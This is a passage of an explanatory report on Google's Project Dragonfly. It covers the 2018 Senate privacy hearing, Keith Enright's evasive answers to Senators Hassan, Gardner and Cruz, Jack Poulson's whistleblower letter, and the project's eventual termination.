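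Zunger and his colleagues had addressed this kind of comparison in their 2017 privacy report. According to The Intercept, they wrote that in China, unlike in Europe or North America, Google would find it difficult or impossible to fight a government request in court, refuse to build a system specifically for surveillance, or even tell people how their data might be used. The joint venture would have widened this difference, because Google itself receives American warrants and can challenge them, but it might never learn of a request that the Chinese police made to its partner.

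### Google's response to the four details

Outside Congress, Google directly disputed only one of the four details in Poulson's letter, the claim that the privacy review had failed. Its denial was general and did not address the reviewers' complaint that they had approved code without knowing it involved user data.

Google partly confirmed the censorship when Pichai said that the company could serve well over 99 percent of queries, which implied that it would not serve the rest. But he never confirmed that Google had a blacklist, and he never discussed the phrases Poulson had found on it.

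Google neither confirmed nor denied the phone number interface. An internal memo gives Poulson's account some support. According to the memo, which The Intercept described three days before he wrote to the Senate, users would have to sign in, and the app would link their searches to their phone numbers. The memo's author accused the developers of building "spying tools" for the Chinese government. Access Now and its co-signatories cited The Intercept's report as evidence that the Chinese partner would have "unilateral access" to the data. That is close to what Poulson described, but it does not establish that Google had built an interface for looking people up by number.

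Google did not publicly address the air quality code either. Gallagher's sources said that Dragonfly teams were adapting the boxes that show weather, sports results and news above the search results. They also said that the air quality figures would come from a source in Beijing, which supports Poulson's claim about where the data came from.

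## What the senators asked and what Google answered

The hearing on 26 September 2018 lasted two and a half hours, and 18 senators spoke. Most asked what a federal privacy law should contain, including whether it should override state laws and how much power it should give the FTC. Three asked Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, about the company's search plans for China: Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and the Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Ted Cruz of Texas. The Intercept had expected Enright to be the first Google representative to have to answer questions about Dragonfly.

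Enright had joined Google in 2011 and led its global privacy legal team. In his opening statement he named four priorities: transparency, user control, security, and data portability (letting people take their data to another service). In his written testimony, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's record, he wrote that Google's products must reflect its privacy commitments "at every stage of their development". This required privacy reviews of designs, engineers who examine code and data flows, and a system for fixing problems before they put users at risk. He wrote that Google had run such a programme for more than seven years.

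### Maggie Hassan on human rights

Hassan said she was disturbed by reports that Google was working on a censored search engine for China. She said it would apparently link people's searches to their phone numbers, making it easier for the government to monitor them and to develop "social credit scores" that can keep people from travelling or going to school. She mentioned that 14 human rights organisations had written to Google, and that members of both parties had asked the company for answers and not received them. She asked how Google would reconcile its stated privacy values with a product that might be used to repress human rights.

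Enright replied that he took pride in Google's record on human rights. He said that, as he understood it, the company was "not in fact close to launching a search product in China", and that it was unclear whether it "would or could" do so later. He added that if Google finalised a plan to launch one, his team would be actively involved and the company would follow its privacy and security controls.

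He did not confirm or deny the link to phone numbers. Hassan asked where he thought the reports were coming from, and he said he wouldn't speculate. She told him it would be in Google's interest to answer Congress, then turned to whether the public could trust companies that make money from people's data.

Enright gave Gardner and Cruz nearly the same answer, as The Intercept pointed out in *Google Executive Declines to Say If China Censors Its Citizens* (2018). Kent Walker also used it in his reply to the rights groups a month later, so the company had evidently agreed on this answer.

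### Cory Gardner on Chinese law

Gardner questioned Apple and Amazon about China before turning to Google. He asked Amazon's witness whether a Chinese company now had access to data that Amazon had stored in the country. The witness said that Chinese law required Amazon to operate through a Chinese subsidiary, but that customers controlled their own data. Gardner pressed him several times and said he wanted to continue the discussion after the hearing.

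Dragonfly's planned joint venture raised the same problem, but Gardner didn't ask Enright about it. He said he understood that Enright was "unlikely to comment on those reports today" and asked instead about Enright's 2015 speech in Singapore. In it, Enright had said that the Asia Pacific region had a tremendous opportunity to build privacy laws that would help people benefit from data. Gardner asked whether China's laws had since moved in a direction that encouraged global engagement and economic opportunity.

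Enright said he had seen no developments in China "that I think would fundamentally shift my assessment". Gardner took this as a no. But Enright's assessment in 2015 had been hopeful, so he could also have meant that he was still hopeful despite the cybersecurity law China passed in 2016. Gardner did not ask which he meant.

Gardner also asked what Enright had meant in 2015 when he said that Google's privacy programme would "remain sensitive to" perspectives from important Asian markets. Enright talked about making the benefits of technology widely available. He repeated that he knew of no plans close to launch, and said he did not think Google could or would launch anything without fully involving its privacy programme. Gardner spent the rest of his time speaking about China's internment camps and the demolition of churches.

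### Ted Cruz and the existence of Dragonfly

Cruz, the last senator to ask questions, learned more than the others by asking simpler ones. He read out Google's 2010 statement that China had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a legal requirement, and asked whether the reports about Dragonfly were accurate. Enright repeated that Google was not close to launching. Cruz then asked whether Project Dragonfly existed and, if so, what it was. Enright replied that a conversation about privacy was not necessarily the place to speculate about possible products. When Cruz said that Enright was not answering the question, Enright said, "There is a Project Dragonfly."

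Google had never publicly confirmed that Project Dragonfly existed until its privacy chief, Enright, did so, according to Deng (2018), in *Google's privacy chief confirms existence of 'censored Chinese search engine' Project Dragonfly*. The confirmation was narrow because Enright did not connect the name to the reported search engine, as CBS News noted. When Senator Cruz asked him directly whether Dragonfly was a search engine for China, Enright started to say that no launch was close. Cruz said he had not asked about timing. Enright then said he did not know exactly what the project covered.

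Enright's answers are hard to accept at face value. Dragonfly had been in the news for eight weeks, and Google had sent Enright, its chief privacy officer, to speak for the company on privacy. Either he had learned very little about a product that reportedly tied people's searches to their phone numbers, or he knew what the project was and kept it from the committee.

Cruz read out Google's own statement on Chinese censorship and, a few minutes later, asked Enright whether China censors its citizens. Enright said that he represented Google on privacy and was not sure he had "an informed opinion" on the matter.

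Cruz also brought up the employees' protests, mainly to criticise the employees. He said more than 3,100 had signed a letter against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme, and 1,400 had signed one against a censored search engine. He asked twice whether the difference concerned Enright. Enright said he was encouraged that employees could voice such concerns. The comparison was misleading because the 1,400 had signed the Code Yellow petition, which called for ethical assessments of both projects but not for Dragonfly's cancellation. Cruz spent his remaining time on whether Google's search results favoured one political party.

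### The privacy review

Enright assured all three senators that his team would be involved before any launch in China. Poulson had told the committee that a privacy review had already failed and that one of the reviewers considered the process "actively subverted". Both could be true, since Poulson was describing a past review and Enright was describing what would happen before a future launch. No senator put Poulson's claim to Enright, either at the hearing or in writing.

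The most useful question the senators could have asked Enright was probably which parts of Dragonfly his colleagues had reviewed, and whether they knew at the time that the code handled user data. He avoided the question about censorship by saying that his job was privacy, but he could not have avoided this one that way. It would also have been difficult for him to reply that the review was still to come, because he had told the committee in writing that Google checked products at every stage of development, and Google had already built a prototype.

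Even if a serious review was due only shortly before launch, it should have been under way by the summer. The Intercept reported that in late July staff had instructions to get Dragonfly into a "launch-ready state" within weeks in case Chinese officials approved it.

The committee came closest to the subject in its written questions. John Thune, the chairman, first asked what Google had done to comply with the 2011 FTC settlement, and quoted the requirement that its privacy programme address risks in "the development and management of new and existing products".

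Google answered that it had one of the most sophisticated compliance programmes in the world. It said it assessed risks every year, trained its staff, and required them to report any suspected privacy incident to a response team. Product launches and changes to existing products were "gated by a unified privacy and security review process". Three outside assessors had each found the programme was "operating effectively".

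Thune had quoted a duty that covers development, but Google described a check before launch. As described, the process would let a team work on a product for more than a year and show it to foreign officials before that check. Google also did not say whether the assessors had looked at unreleased products. Even their approval offers limited reassurance. A week before the hearing, Access Now had warned the committee in a letter that Facebook was under a similar FTC settlement, also with outside assessments, when Cambridge Analytica obtained its users' data.

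The requirement to report incidents is also relevant to Poulson's account, because he had written that employees raised each of his four details inside Google "to no avail". Thune could have asked whether any of those complaints had reached the response team and what the team had done about them, but his follow-up questions were about other matters.

Little suggests that Poulson's footnote about the settlement prompted Thune's question. Poulson had not mentioned the $22.5 million penalty that Google paid in 2012 over allegations that it had violated the settlement, but Thune asked about that too. Most of Thune's other questions concerned outside apps with access to people's Gmail, a subject he had been pursuing since July, and a flaw in the social network Google+ that could have exposed the data of nearly 500,000 users. The flaw, which Google disclosed on 8 October, after the hearing, gave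 Thune an obvious reason of his own to ask about the settlement.

Poulson's footnote would have been a good basis for further questions. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, complained at the hearing that the FTC can generally fine a company only for breaking an existing settlement. Google had already reached a settlement and paid a penalty. If engineers had misled Google's privacy reviewers, the FTC would have been in a stronger position to act against Google than against most companies.

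### The letter's place in the record

No senator mentioned Poulson. At the end of the hearing, Thune named six organisations whose letters he was adding to the record. Five were business or trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, and the other was a company that makes an app for deleting personal data from cars. The committee printed Poulson's letter in the appendix of the official record, between letters from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Consumer Federation of America, but the record did not appear until 2025.

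Hassan's question overlapped with the letter, but this does not show that Poulson influenced her. The rights groups had published their appeal on 28 August, and the press had reported the link to phone numbers in mid-September. Hassan cited "reports" as her source. Nobody asked about the details that would have pointed more clearly to Poulson, such as the interface for the Chinese partner or the air quality code.

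### What became of Poulson's requests

Poulson had asked the committee to get Enright to respond to the rights groups' concerns. Hassan partly did this by citing the groups and asking about human rights, but she did not raise their specific requests, such as a renewed promise to stay out of censored search. Enright did not mention the groups in his reply.

Poulson had also wanted senators to ask how Google was meeting its privacy commitments under the AI Principles and the Global Network Initiative. No senator asked this at the hearing. The written questions to Enright and his answers did not mention the Initiative, but the AI Principles came up in the answer to Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, who had asked how Google limited its use of customer data. The company volunteered that all its development of AI technology had to meet the standards in the Principles.

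Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, asked directly about the Principles, requesting specific examples of how Google had applied its privacy principle to its AI research in China. Google gave no examples, but said that all its work went through "rigorous privacy and other reviews" and that its Beijing team worked on basic questions in algorithm development and on health applications. Neither she nor Google mentioned Dragonfly, so Google could answer as if the question concerned only its research centre.

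She then asked what precedent Google would set for its work under other undemocratic governments if it adopted privacy rules required by a government like China's. Poulson had made a very similar argument in his resignation letter. Google replied that it served countries with different histories, institutions and "cultural sensitivities", and therefore different approaches to privacy. It said it had to comply with local law and designed its privacy programme to meet both the law and its own standards. Google did not say what it would do when the law and its standards conflict, as they would if Chinese police demanded a dissident's searches.

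Other positions in Google's written answers are hard to reconcile with Dragonfly. Google told Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, that laws forcing companies to store data inside a country could weaken privacy and security, but it would have had to obey such a law in China. It told Cortez Masto that people's search queries deserve the same protection as "letters filed in a drawer". Under the plan Poulson described, a partner company could have looked up users' queries by phone number.

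A second round of questions might have brought this out. Hassan told Enright at the hearing that she looked forward to "continued dialogue" about China. But Hassan, Gardner and Cruz were not among the nine senators whose written questions to him appear in the record.

### Protection for whistleblowers

No one at the hearing responded to Poulson's request that the committee protect future whistleblowers. When Cruz asked about the petitions, Enright said he was proud that Google let employees voice their opinions "right up to the senior-most leadership". The senators had Poulson's letter, which described a clampdown, but none of them challenged Enright's statement.

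American law would probably still not protect a disclosure like Poulson's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of advanced AI. It mainly covers warnings about catastrophic dangers, so it would not have helped a search researcher reporting censorship. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would cover reports to Congress, but Poulson would have had to link his concerns to a violation of federal law or a serious danger to public safety, public health or national security.

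### The end of Dragonfly

The Commerce Committee held its second privacy hearing on 10 October. The witnesses were a European regulator, a Californian campaigner and two privacy advocates, so senators could not question anyone from Google.

Congress next questioned Google on 11 December, when Sundar Pichai testified before the House Judiciary Committee. He said Google had no plans to launch a search product in China "right now" and described the work as an internal effort. He also acknowledged that more than 100 people had worked on it at one point. Enright had been willing to say much less, but press reports had put the number at about 300. David Cicilline, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked Pichai to rule out launching a tool for censorship and surveillance in China while he was chief executive. Pichai declined, saying Google had a duty to explore ways of giving people access to information.

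Less than a week later, The Intercept reported that Dragonfly had "effectively ended". The team had lost its 265.com data, and Google had moved groups of engineers to other projects. In March 2019, however, The Intercept reported that employees had found hundreds of changes made to Dragonfly's code since December. They suspected work was continuing, although one source thought the engineers might only be finishing what they had started. Google denied that anyone was still working on it.

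On 16 July 2019, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs and public policy, appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked him about Dragonfly, and Bhatia replied that Google had "terminated" it, according to *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019), from Hawley's office.
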